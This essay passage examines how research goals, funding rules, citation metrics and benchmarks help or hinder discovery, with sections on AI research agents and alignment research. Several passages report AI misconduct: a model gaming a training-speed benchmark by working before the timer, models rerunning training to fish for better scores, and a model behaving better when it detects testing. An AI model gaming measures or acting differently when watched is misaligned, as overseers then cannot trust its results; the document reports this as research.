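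Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to explain why the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. In his view, this rule distributes effort among research programmes in the way that benefits society most. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes findings can be replicated, while the rule discourages scientists from checking. A community could then divide its effort efficiently and still publish many false results, which are poor stepping stones for later research.

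### Scientists on a landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, drop the assumption that scientists know the odds. Their simulated scientists move around a 101-by-101 grid. Each square is one approach to a research topic, and its height is the significance of what that approach would reveal. Most squares have no significance, but the grid has two smooth hills.

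"Followers" move to the best neighbouring square that somebody has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer unvisited squares and turn back if the ground falls. A third group ignores everyone else and climbs whenever the ground rises. In the first results, 400 followers found 17% of the significant squares in 1,000 rounds, while 400 mavericks found 90% in 200. Adding 10 mavericks to 100 followers raised the community's coverage from 7% to 15%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers to explore.

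They recommended having a few mavericks among many followers. But in their model, which doesn't include costs, mavericks alone did better than any mixture, so the recommendation depends on also assuming that mavericks cost more to support.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that much of the mavericks' advantage came from programming errors. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the code also let them move to one of equal height. On flat ground, a follower would step back and forth between two squares for the rest of the run, because the square it had just left counted as visited and was equally high. A different fault made the independent climbers stand still 98% of the time on flat ground.

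Alexander and colleagues corrected both errors and ran the model again. With 100 scientists and 200 rounds, the independent climbers explored 67% of the significant squares, the mavericks 37% and the followers 23%. Adding 50 mavericks to 100 followers no longer led the followers to explore more, and their own coverage fell from 23% to 21%.

Neither version is a good test of the stepping-stone argument, because these landscapes contain little deception. Anyone who keeps climbing a smooth hill reaches its top, and the worst that can happen is that everyone chooses the lower hill. The results therefore offer little evidence for or against avoiding objectives, either before or after the correction.

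Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, in which a scientist's position is a list of up to 96 beliefs and the value of each belief depends on some of the others. When those values were random, scientists who copied one another's improvements ended up no better off than those who worked alone, because a change that helped one person's set of beliefs might harm another's. In a second version, beliefs were worth more when they agreed with neighbouring beliefs. With 96 beliefs, each depending on eight others, copying cut the time needed from about 995 steps to 253. They conclude that the benefit of learning from others depends on the shape of the landscape, about which scientists know very little. The no-free-lunch theorem leads to much the same conclusion.

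*The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2015) makes a better case for mixing different kinds of scientist. Thoma objects that followers in the earlier model spend much of their time repeating other people's work, which real scientists have little reason to do. In her model, nobody sets out to repeat work. "Explorers" move as far as they can from what others have done, and "extractors" choose an unvisited square close to the best result they can see.

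The outcome depends on how far scientists can see and move. When they were limited to neighbouring squares, a group of 40 explorers found 15% of the total significance in 50 rounds, while an even mixture of explorers and extractors found 8%. The extractors could rarely see where a successful explorer had been. With a range of three squares or more, mixed groups did best. They still did best when scientists could move anywhere, but progress slowed because extractors crowded onto the higher hill and neglected the other.

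At a range of ten squares, each extractor in a mixed group found more than four times as much as each explorer. Yet groups with some explorers found more overall than extractors alone. Their results also varied much less, with a standard deviation after 150 rounds of 3.1 percentage points for groups with 40% explorers, compared with 12.5 for extractors alone. A funder that renewed grants according to each scientist's own output would remove the explorers first and slow down everybody else. Of these models, Thoma's best supports Stanley and Lehman's claim about variety, but its explorers still turn back when the ground falls, so their search is still partly guided by what is worth finding.

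### Adding a funder to the landscape

In all of these models, scientists choose their own projects. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds an agency that decides who can continue. Grants last two to seven years, and each simulation run covers 50 years. When a grant ends, its holder competes with newcomers, who propose projects at random places on a landscape with many hills. Avin compares five rules for choosing among the applicants.

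| Rule | Which proposals win |
|---|---|
| Peer review | The most valuable ones within two squares of present or past projects |
| Lottery | A random selection |
| Mixture | Half by peer review within that range, half by lottery outside it |
| Past funding | Existing grant holders only |
| Perfect knowledge | The most valuable ones anywhere |

The value of projects changes as research proceeds. Repeating a finished project has no value. In the fuller version of the model, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and creates a new hill of valuable projects elsewhere.

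On grids of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery and the mixture generally did better than peer review. The agency with perfect knowledge did best when projects lost value only by being finished. In the fuller version, it did no better than the lottery on large landscapes, because it knew only what each project was worth on the day of the award, and other people's discoveries could change that value before the project ended.

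The crucial assumption is that reviewers have a range of two squares, judging every project within it perfectly and rejecting everything beyond it. Increasing the range helped peer review, though the mixture still did better even at four or five squares. Avin bases the range on the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reading it as evidence that scores fall sharply when more than 70% of a proposal's terms are new. But the experiment is weak evidence for a range of two squares, because it counted new pairs of keywords, and a proposal can have many new pairs without any new keywords.

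Other assumptions also favour the lottery. One is that every applicant is equally competent and completes the project, so a random draw never wastes money on someone who can't do the work. Another is that new hills appear in random places, which suits a rule that funds random places. Avin acknowledges that the changes in value favour diversity, and warns against basing policy on a single idealised model. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* says that the success of a mixture "may be expected", since peer review favours established topics and science also needs people to look for undiscovered ones.

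Avin's results support Stanley and Lehman's worry that reviewers miss projects far from existing work. They aren't a reason to ignore what reviewers know, because the mixture still gives half its grants to the best projects the reviewers can see. They also don't show that half is the right amount, because Avin tried only that one proportion.

### Paying for early failure

A funder that has decided how much exploration it wants still has to persuade scientists to do it. In *Motivating Innovation*, the economist Gustavo Manso (2011) considers a person who works for two periods and can use an old method or a new one. The old method succeeds with a known probability p. The new method's probability is uncertain, and the person's best estimate of it is a. One success would raise that estimate to b. Trying the new method first, and going back to the old one after a failure, gives more successes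 on average if

a > p / [1 + (b − p)]

Suppose the old method works half the time. The new one has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it works 90% of the time. Otherwise it never works. Then a is 0.36, b is 0.9, and the right-hand side is about 0.357. The new method is barely worth trying, even though it is more likely than the old one to fail in the first period. Manso notes that people should accept a larger initial sacrifice if they have more periods ahead or a team that can use the discovery, which agrees with the example of the ten teams.

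If a funder ends the grant after a failure in the first period, a scientist who starts with the new method can expect 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.68 successes, against 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 with the old one. This rule makes the old method the better choice, even though each method's chances of success haven't changed.

Manso's solution is a contract with terms like HHMI's, except that it may even reward early failure, so that someone who fails and then succeeds can earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The employer also has to commit to the contract for the long term and tell people promptly how they are doing. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which this kind of pay encouraged innovation. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that reviewing research after it is finished may also encourage risk-taking.

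Tolerance has a drawback, because the people in Manso's model can also do nothing. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness as well as exploration, so its overall effect can be positive or negative. The contract also depends on the employer recognising success at the end of each period, which is easier for a company testing a product than for an agency funding basic research. Manso's argument supports patience with people who are exploring, but the employer still decides what counts as success.

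### Numbers a funder would need

Nobody has measured the main quantities in these models for a real field of research. They include the chance that a year of exploration finds a better method, how much better such methods tend to be, and how much explorers' chances overlap. Kitcher's k, which determines whether ambition alone will spread people out, is also unknown, and so is the distance at which reviewers stop recognising good work. The delay before other teams adopt a new method is probably the easiest to estimate, since citations and equipment records give some indication of it.

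A funder could learn something about the chance of success by funding a few exploratory projects first. This would be useful because, in the first example, a lone team needs more than 6 years if that chance is 0.1 and more than 51 years if it is 0.01. Ten projects would be too few to tell which is closer, because all ten would fail about 35% of the time even if the chance were 0.1. With thirty projects, the probability that all would fail is about 4% if each has a 0.1 chance of success and 74% if each has a 0.01 chance.

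Such a test includes only successes that people have recognised by the time the funder counts them. A funder using it would have counted the Yellowstone bacterium as a failure for about twenty years.

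## Metrics and benchmarks in science and in AI research

A funder has to decide what counts as success before it can judge whether exploration has worked. Universities and agencies often use citations, while AI researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. People can cheat on both, but the stepping-stone argument is mainly about cases where a measure is misleading even though everyone is honest and the numbers are right.

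### Gaming and deception

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it describes. kingcnut cites Goodhart's law and Campbell's law as reasons to be wary of objectives.

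AI models can game a measure too. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that researchers at Fulcrum asked several models to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 improved on the best known time by a measured 22.0%. The gain fell to 7.6% after the researchers removed changes that affected only the recorded time, such as doing part of the work before the timer started.

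A metric can fail to identify a stepping stone even when nobody games it. Sixteenth-century astronomers could score a theory by how accurately it predicted the positions of the planets. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543, his predictions were about as accurate as those of the old Earth-centred system, so the score gave astronomers little reason to switch. Yet his system was a stepping stone to Johannes Kepler's, which kept the sun at the centre, replaced the circular orbits with ellipses and predicted the planets' positions far more accurately.

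Auditors can catch gaming by checking how somebody obtained a score. An audit would not have helped the astronomers, because their scores were correct. They needed to know what someone else could later do with the theory.

### How citations treat novel papers

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *A Cautionary Tale in the Quest for Novelty*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles from 2001 over 14 years. They scored each article's novelty by counting the pairs of journals in its reference list that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant subjects. Only 11% of the articles had any new pair, and those scoring in the top 1% of their field were classed as "highly novel". NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) puts the number of articles at 773,311 and gives the example of Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who turned to biology and the cloning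 of cells in the 1950s.

In the first three years after publication, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most-cited 1% of their field. From the fourth year they were more likely, and after 14 years their odds were 40% higher. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show a clear advantage.

The final advantage is small in absolute terms. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of becoming a big hit, 40% higher odds raise that to about 1.4%, so 1,000 highly novel articles would include 14 big hits instead of 10. The delay matters more to a funder. If a committee reviews scientists after three years, it will mark down the papers that are more likely to do well later. The HHMI investigators would have looked no better than the prize winners at that point.

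Another of the study's results is closer to what Stanley and Lehman mean by a stepping stone. Wang and colleagues compared highly novel articles with ordinary ones with the same number of citations. The novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by some other big hit. This suggests that two papers with the same citation count can differ in what they lead to, but it isn't conclusive, because authors also cite papers they didn't need.

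Highly novel papers were more likely to be top-cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own, so a panel drawn from one discipline may miss their value. They also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average citations, was 18% lower. This seems to conflict with the evidence that the *Cell* journals favoured novel manuscripts, but that study only followed papers submitted to those journals, and authors may not send their most unusual work there.

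A paper can also deserve its low citation count. Musser's *Risky Business* (2026) describes a study of 26 million papers in which slightly more than 7% of papers by veterans of a discipline reached the most-cited 5%, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. The further scientists moved from their own field, the worse their papers did. The researchers attribute this more to the difficulty of learning a new field than to hostility to outsiders, partly because the penalty was the same for older and younger scientists.

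Citation counts are misleading about novel work only in the short term, since after 14 years it tends to have more citations than other work. Funders can't wait that long to renew a grant, but they can count citations over longer periods when they evaluate a whole programme, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

### Whether risky research pays the scientist

Scientists who expect funders to count citations may avoid risky projects. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tested whether riskier research in biomedical chemistry receives enough extra citations to make up for the risk. They used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, an American database of medical papers, to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals once an article had mentioned both. A later article could repeat a known link, make a new link between known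 chemicals, or "jump" by introducing a chemical not yet in the network.

If p is a project's chance of producing a publication, its expected citations are p times the average for published articles of its kind. A new link is as good a bet as a repeat when

p(new) × 11.00 = p(repeat) × 8.38

so its chance of success has to be at least 0.76 times that of a repeat. The same calculation for a jump gives 0.65.

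| Strategy | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations per article | Success rate needed, relative to a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | 1 |
| Link known chemicals | 12.4% | 11.00 | 0.76 |
| Introduce a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 0.65 |

If 80% of repeat projects lead to a publication, 61% of new-link projects and 52% of jumps would have to do so for their extra citations to make up for the added risk. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed that often, and conclude that the extra citations aren't enough. But they had no data on failed projects, so their conclusion depends on a guess about the failure rate. It also assumes that failed projects produce nothing, when a chemist whose new idea fails may still get an ordinary paper out of the experiments. Some jumps may be less risky than they look, since a routine variation on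 a known drug can count as a new chemical.

Between 1983 and 2008, the number of untried links between known chemicals rose from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Most of the untried links were probably worthless, but the proportions of repeats, new links and jumps hardly changed, so chemists did not respond much to the growing number of openings. This result doesn't depend on the failure rate.

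Some scientists still took risks. Foster and colleagues found that winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists, and they suggest that people occasionally take such risks in the hope of exceptional recognition. A reward of this kind favours scientists whose careers can survive a failure. Novel papers in this data already receive more citations, but scientists lose out when a risky project produces no paper at all. A funder could reduce that loss by paying for the attempt, much as in Manso's contract.

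### Two filters in AI research

The last case study in Stanley and Lehman's book is their own field, AI. They argue that AI researchers use two rules of thumb to decide which algorithms deserve attention. The "experimentalist" rule favours algorithms that beat existing ones on benchmarks. The "theoretical" rule favours algorithms with mathematical proofs of good behaviour, such as a proof that the algorithm will find an answer quickly.

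Stanley and Lehman compare the whole field of AI research to a search in which algorithms are the candidates. Suppose an established method recognises 90% of the pictures in a test after twenty years of improvement, and a new one recognises 80%. Researchers who follow the experimentalist rule would reject the new method. If more work would have raised its score to 99%, they would have discarded a stepping stone, even though the test measured both methods correctly.

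Requiring proofs also narrows the search. A theorem holds only under its assumptions, so researchers who insist on theorems keep to algorithms that satisfy those assumptions. Stanley and Lehman, in a passage quoted by kingcnut, say this blinds the field to "every path forward that breaks the assumptions". They also cite J. N. Hooker, a specialist in optimisation, who complained that most experiments on such algorithms "resemble track meets more than scientific endeavors". Such experiments show which algorithm performed best but not why, and researchers often need to know why to build the next one.

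Judging algorithms by benchmark results can cause harm even if reviewers accept some weak ones, because a student who needs publications will choose a method that can beat existing ones. Stanley and Lehman want reviewers to ask where an algorithm might lead, which again relies on people's sense of what is interesting.

### Neural networks before and after ImageNet

Neural networks are a good test of the case study because they did badly by both rules for years and then became the dominant approach in the field.

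In the 1970s many leading researchers thought that language and reasoning worked by manipulating symbols according to rules. The National Science Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research nevertheless funded James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton to model human cognition with networks of simple units, according to Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI's rise* (2024). McClelland and Rumelhart wanted to explain how people use context to recognise letters and words, and McClelland has said, "I was never thinking about building an AI." In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in a paper the power of backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that a program can correct it. Today's deep learning systems depend on backpropagation.

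Neural networks attracted much interest in the late 1980s, but it later faded. By around 2000 many researchers preferred support vector machines, which performed well and had theoretical guarantees. Training a support vector machine always reaches the best solution to its optimization problem, and theorems limit how badly it can do on new data. Neural networks had no comparable guarantees, and on the small datasets of the time they often performed no better. A few groups kept working on them, and from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton.

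A benchmark then changed most people's minds. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, in 2009, and an annual contest began in 2010. Programs trained on about 1.2 million pictures, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Within about two years neural networks dominated the contest.

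The history of neural networks before 2012 supports Stanley and Lehman. The networks needed funding while they still performed worse than other methods, and the early money came from people with another purpose. That purpose was related, since a model of how people read words is fairly close to a program that reads them. The same history contradicts any general case against benchmarks. Without a shared test, supporters of the older methods could have gone on doubting the networks for much longer. ImageNet also contained enough pictures to reveal what a large network could do, which smaller tests had not, and so it corrected the conclusions drawn from older benchmarks.

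Benchmark-led work can also produce stepping stones. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer to improve translation and supported it mainly with scores on two translation tests. The design proved useful for far more than translation, and today's language models are built on it.

One famous success isn't enough to determine how much money should go to methods that perform worse than their competitors, because nobody has counted the unfashionable methods that researchers kept working on for thirty years without success.

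### Why shared tests can work

Protein-structure prediction is a strong case for benchmarks. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given entrants the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes have been worked out in laboratories but not yet published. Assessors score the entrants' predicted shapes out of 100. The scores are difficult to game because nobody outside the laboratories has seen the answers.

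On the contest's hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 or less until 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020. The contest gave the developers a clear target and persuaded biologists that the result was real. It also shows how long a good target can exist before anyone reaches it. AlphaFold needed decades of experimental data on protein shapes, and its second version used a form of attention, the transformer's central technique, which was developed in work on language. The benchmark guided the last steps well, but people who weren't trying to predict protein shapes took some of the earlier ones.

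A ranking on one test is useful only if it holds elsewhere. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet pictures by copying the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed almost the same. Years of competition on the original pictures had not reduced the ranking to a measure of how well programs exploited the test's quirks, which is a better result than Goodhart's law would lead one to expect.

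Language models are harder to rank, because developers train them on different material and some have had more practice at the kind of question in a given test. In 2025 Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave 61 models the same practice on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks than they did without it. Hardt's group describes this as measuring a model's potential. Stanley and Lehman would probably like the method, because it scores what a model can become after further training. But it measures potential only one step ahead, and it could not have shown in 1990 what neural networks would do when trained on a million pictures.

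Even a sound benchmark ranking may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Their research group, Epoch AI, tested models on its own staff's tasks. In November 2026 two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly level on the group's index of benchmark results. On the staff's tasks, however, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models in that test met the standard the group expects of its employees.

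### AI tools and the range of topics

AI also affects which questions other scientists study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

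Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues mapped the papers by similarity, as Earle and colleagues did with Picbreeder images, and measured how wide a region samples of papers with and without AI covered. The region was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which means many researchers were building on the same result without building on each other's work.

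Hao and colleagues compare this to a crowd climbing one popular mountain. The best explanation they found was the availability of data, since AI use had grown most where data were plentiful. A topic's earlier impact and its priority for funders made little difference. If that is right, the tools draw scientists towards questions that already have large datasets and away from work that has none, such as a survey of unknown bacteria in a hot spring.

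However, the effect is small, and it is a difference between two groups of papers. AI papers make up under 1% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like 4.63%. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which may put them closer together in such a space even when their subjects differ. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, so the study provides only early evidence about language models. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

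However, they also found that the papers that cited a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those that cited a comparable paper without AI. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) also associates AI use with more novel papers and more citations, in the short and long term. These findings can all be true, since each scientist may try something new for their own field while many fields adopt the same techniques and favour the same kinds of problem.

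### AI agents that work towards a score

An AI agent doing AI research usually has to improve a benchmark score with limited computing time. The best agents are now very good at choosing experiments under these conditions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model or expert chose which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor.

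They measured efficiency by how much computing time each needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = hours the best expert needed ÷ hours the model needed

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The models still had weaknesses. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check how much results varied by chance, whereas the best experts began by measuring this.

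Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a known part or included a part that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 included a new part, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions didn't include any new parts either; 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. With a clear score and 40 hours, combining known parts may be the sensible approach for both people and models.

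In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from two models. The models' multipliers roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. In almost every run the models built their own test. Opus 4.5 mostly made its test from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Research without the stated measure was therefore still directed, because the models still had a goal and invented another measure of progress towards it.

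Longer projects have gone less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing earlier methods. Fable 5 found no useful method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

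Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method also fell short. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but stopped after several poor results. It may have made a mistake, but its behavior is also consistent with abandoning a good method because the score hadn't risen yet.

MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports another test, in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The faults included poor backtracking and unimaginative responses when a research design turned out to be flawed. In Epoch AI's November tests, models similarly reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

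Choosing a question seems harder for models than designing a study. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic has tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Agreement with experts is a doubtful target for a model meant to find what they overlook, but a model that can't yet predict their preferences is unlikely to improve on them.

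Progress can still be fast. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Combining and tuning known ideas can evidently advance a field a great deal. Hall and Myers note that AI is also quickly solving very complex open problems in mathematics, which is a reason not to treat these tests as a limit on what models can discover.

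However, METR's estimate partly measures progress on an index of benchmarks, so it can't show whether the same research is also finding the ideas that later progress will need. If automated laboratories keep only what raises a score, they could improve quickly for years and still neglect today's equivalent of neural networks in 2000, whatever that may be. Gaming of benchmarks adds to the problem, because people have to check reported gains before anyone can build on them.

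Automation also makes the alternative cheaper. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, against about $9,123 for an expert. Novelty search needed roughly 35,000 attempts on the hard maze. That many attempts would cost just under $10 million with Opus 5.5, which a large AI company could easily afford, and over $300 million with experts. So the objection that scientists can't afford to explore so widely is weaker in AI research than in a field where each trial needs a telescope or a group of patients.

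Someone or something would still have to choose which of the 35,000 results to examine further. Jeff Clune and colleagues have tried using a language model for this, reasoning that it has learned from human writing what people find interesting. The soda-can lids in the rebuilt Picbreeder illustrate the risk of relying on one model's judgments of what is interesting. A laboratory could compare research with and without a benchmark by giving two groups of agents the same budget, asking only one group to improve a benchmark score, and then letting fresh agents build on both sets of results. Each attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests took at most five days, so several rounds would fit into a few months.

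## What the argument implies for AI alignment research

Stanley and Lehman use AI research as a case study in their book, but they discuss how to find better algorithms, not safer ones. They don't seem to have worked out what their argument implies for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The closest work is *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, which Lehman wrote with Adrien Ecoffet and Jeff Clune in 2020. But that paper is about how to keep an AI system safe when it searches without a fixed goal and nobody can predict what it will produce.

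Some people in the field have made similar arguments. The software company AE Studio suspects that the main lines of alignment research have settled on "local maxima", much as the maze robots settled in a dead end near the exit. The start-up Conjecture wanted more people to attack the problem in more varied ways. Both base their arguments on how large and unexplored the subject is. Nobody has run a trial on alignment research comparable to the maze experiments or the grant studies, so applying that evidence here is an inference. The inference is weak in places because alignment research may face a deadline and some of its results could do harm.

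### Plans that start from safe AI

Many alignment researchers imagine a future in which advanced AI has gone well and ask what would have to happen first. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, for example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists milestones that include a global pause in AI development, AI systems that can do alignment research themselves, and better ways to see inside models. Naming stepping stones before anyone has reached them helps only if the list is right. Most of these milestones are broad, however. Hundreds of different projects could improve how well people see inside models, just as hardly any biology fell outside Bush's aim of "better health".

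Researchers call the reasoning that connects a project to safe AI its "theory of change", and funders often ask for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants sharpen their theories of change before expert reviewers and a board chose 60. About 87% of the applications were rejected at the first stage, while 59% of the shortlisted ones were funded, so an unusual idea was most likely to be rejected before there was a full proposal for it.

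The fund's aims are still fairly loose. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges its questions by discipline and invites projects on problems it doesn't list. The projects the panel funded include two that don't look much like a safe AI system. In one, economists will study when an AI system should deliberately forget things. In the other, two Stanford researchers will test a training method whose results are easier to predict.

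Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) steered applicants more firmly. The foundation, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas, with a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those for which it set a high bar. It advised anyone considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose a starred one. One starred area was "control evaluations", in which one team plays an AI that is trying to sabotage its developers and another team tries to catch it. Open Philanthropy (2025) expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months and asked for only 300 words at first, so submitting a strange idea took little work. But researchers who need money will check which areas are starred before they decide what to propose, so a call like this can narrow a field without rejecting anybody.

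### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal activity produces its answers. Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks problems it thinks must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. For each, it chooses a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should show whether the work is making progress.

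The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many separate features for people to interpret. It had measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct that activity. The score improved, but the researchers learned little from it about whether the features were useful. They learned more by testing the features on tasks. For example, they had predicted that detectors built from the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. Sparse autoencoders were good, however, at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

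This case could be used both for and against Stanley and Lehman's argument. The reconstruction score misled the team for months, as their account of proxies predicts, and testing on tasks exposed the problem. But the tool did badly on tasks set in advance and well at unexpected discoveries, as one would expect of a stepping stone. The team reduced its work on the tool, though it says it did so because the field was investing too much in the tool, not because the tool was useless.

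The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at detecting that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

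Yet Lindsey's group works differently from how the DeepMind team advises most people to work. Its members pick an interesting question and follow their curiosity until they understand what is happening. Lindsey finds set tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. So the best example supporting the use of tasks to judge research came from a group that mostly chooses its steps by interest. The DeepMind team regards the group as unusually successful at exploration and doubts that many others could do the same.

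It does leave some room for curiosity. Researchers may explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then have to show that they have found something that helps with a real task, which they can choose afterwards. If they have found nothing, they may extend the period once. This rule would stop somebody wasting a year, but it would also have stopped most of the people who kept working on neural networks in the 1990s.

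In the discussion under the post, one critic comes very close to the stepping-stone argument, writing that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance", and that Darwin could not have given one before he had his theory. Another participant replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and wants some fraction of the field to do it, but says too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. It therefore accepts the weak conclusion, that some work should go ahead without a stated aim, and its disagreement with the critics is over how much. Nobody in the exchange counts how many researchers do directed or undirected work.

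### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his own view, not his team's. He still wants to understand neural networks completely. He compares most current methods to debugging a program by printing messages from it, which gives a few confusing clues at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also thinks methods that work for unknown reasons may fail without warning on future models that differ from today's.

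Gao's evidence of progress is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their explanation used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team trains models with very few connections, and can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity in those models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these are new models built to be easy to read, and he can only guess that the method will extend to existing ones.

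He wants better measures of how faithfully an explanation matches a model, which researchers would then "hillclimb", so he is not defending research without objectives. Every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures proposed, so researchers use weaker ones. A score that is zero everywhere can't guide a search, and a weaker score may reward explanations that never lead to a complete one. Complete understanding is an ambitious objective in Stanley and Lehman's sense, so their strong conclusion would count against aiming at it too.

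Their argument for variety gives Gao more support. One commenter on his post calls full understanding "probably impossible" but would still include most of the ambitious research in the field's portfolio, because it seems especially likely to make new things possible. Another is glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying different approaches and publishing both. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* offers less hope for coexistence, warning that when a field judges work by both understanding and improvement on a metric, the metric comes to dominate. The long-standing preference for algorithms that win benchmarks suggests this could happen, although so far the two kinds of interpretability research continue side by side.

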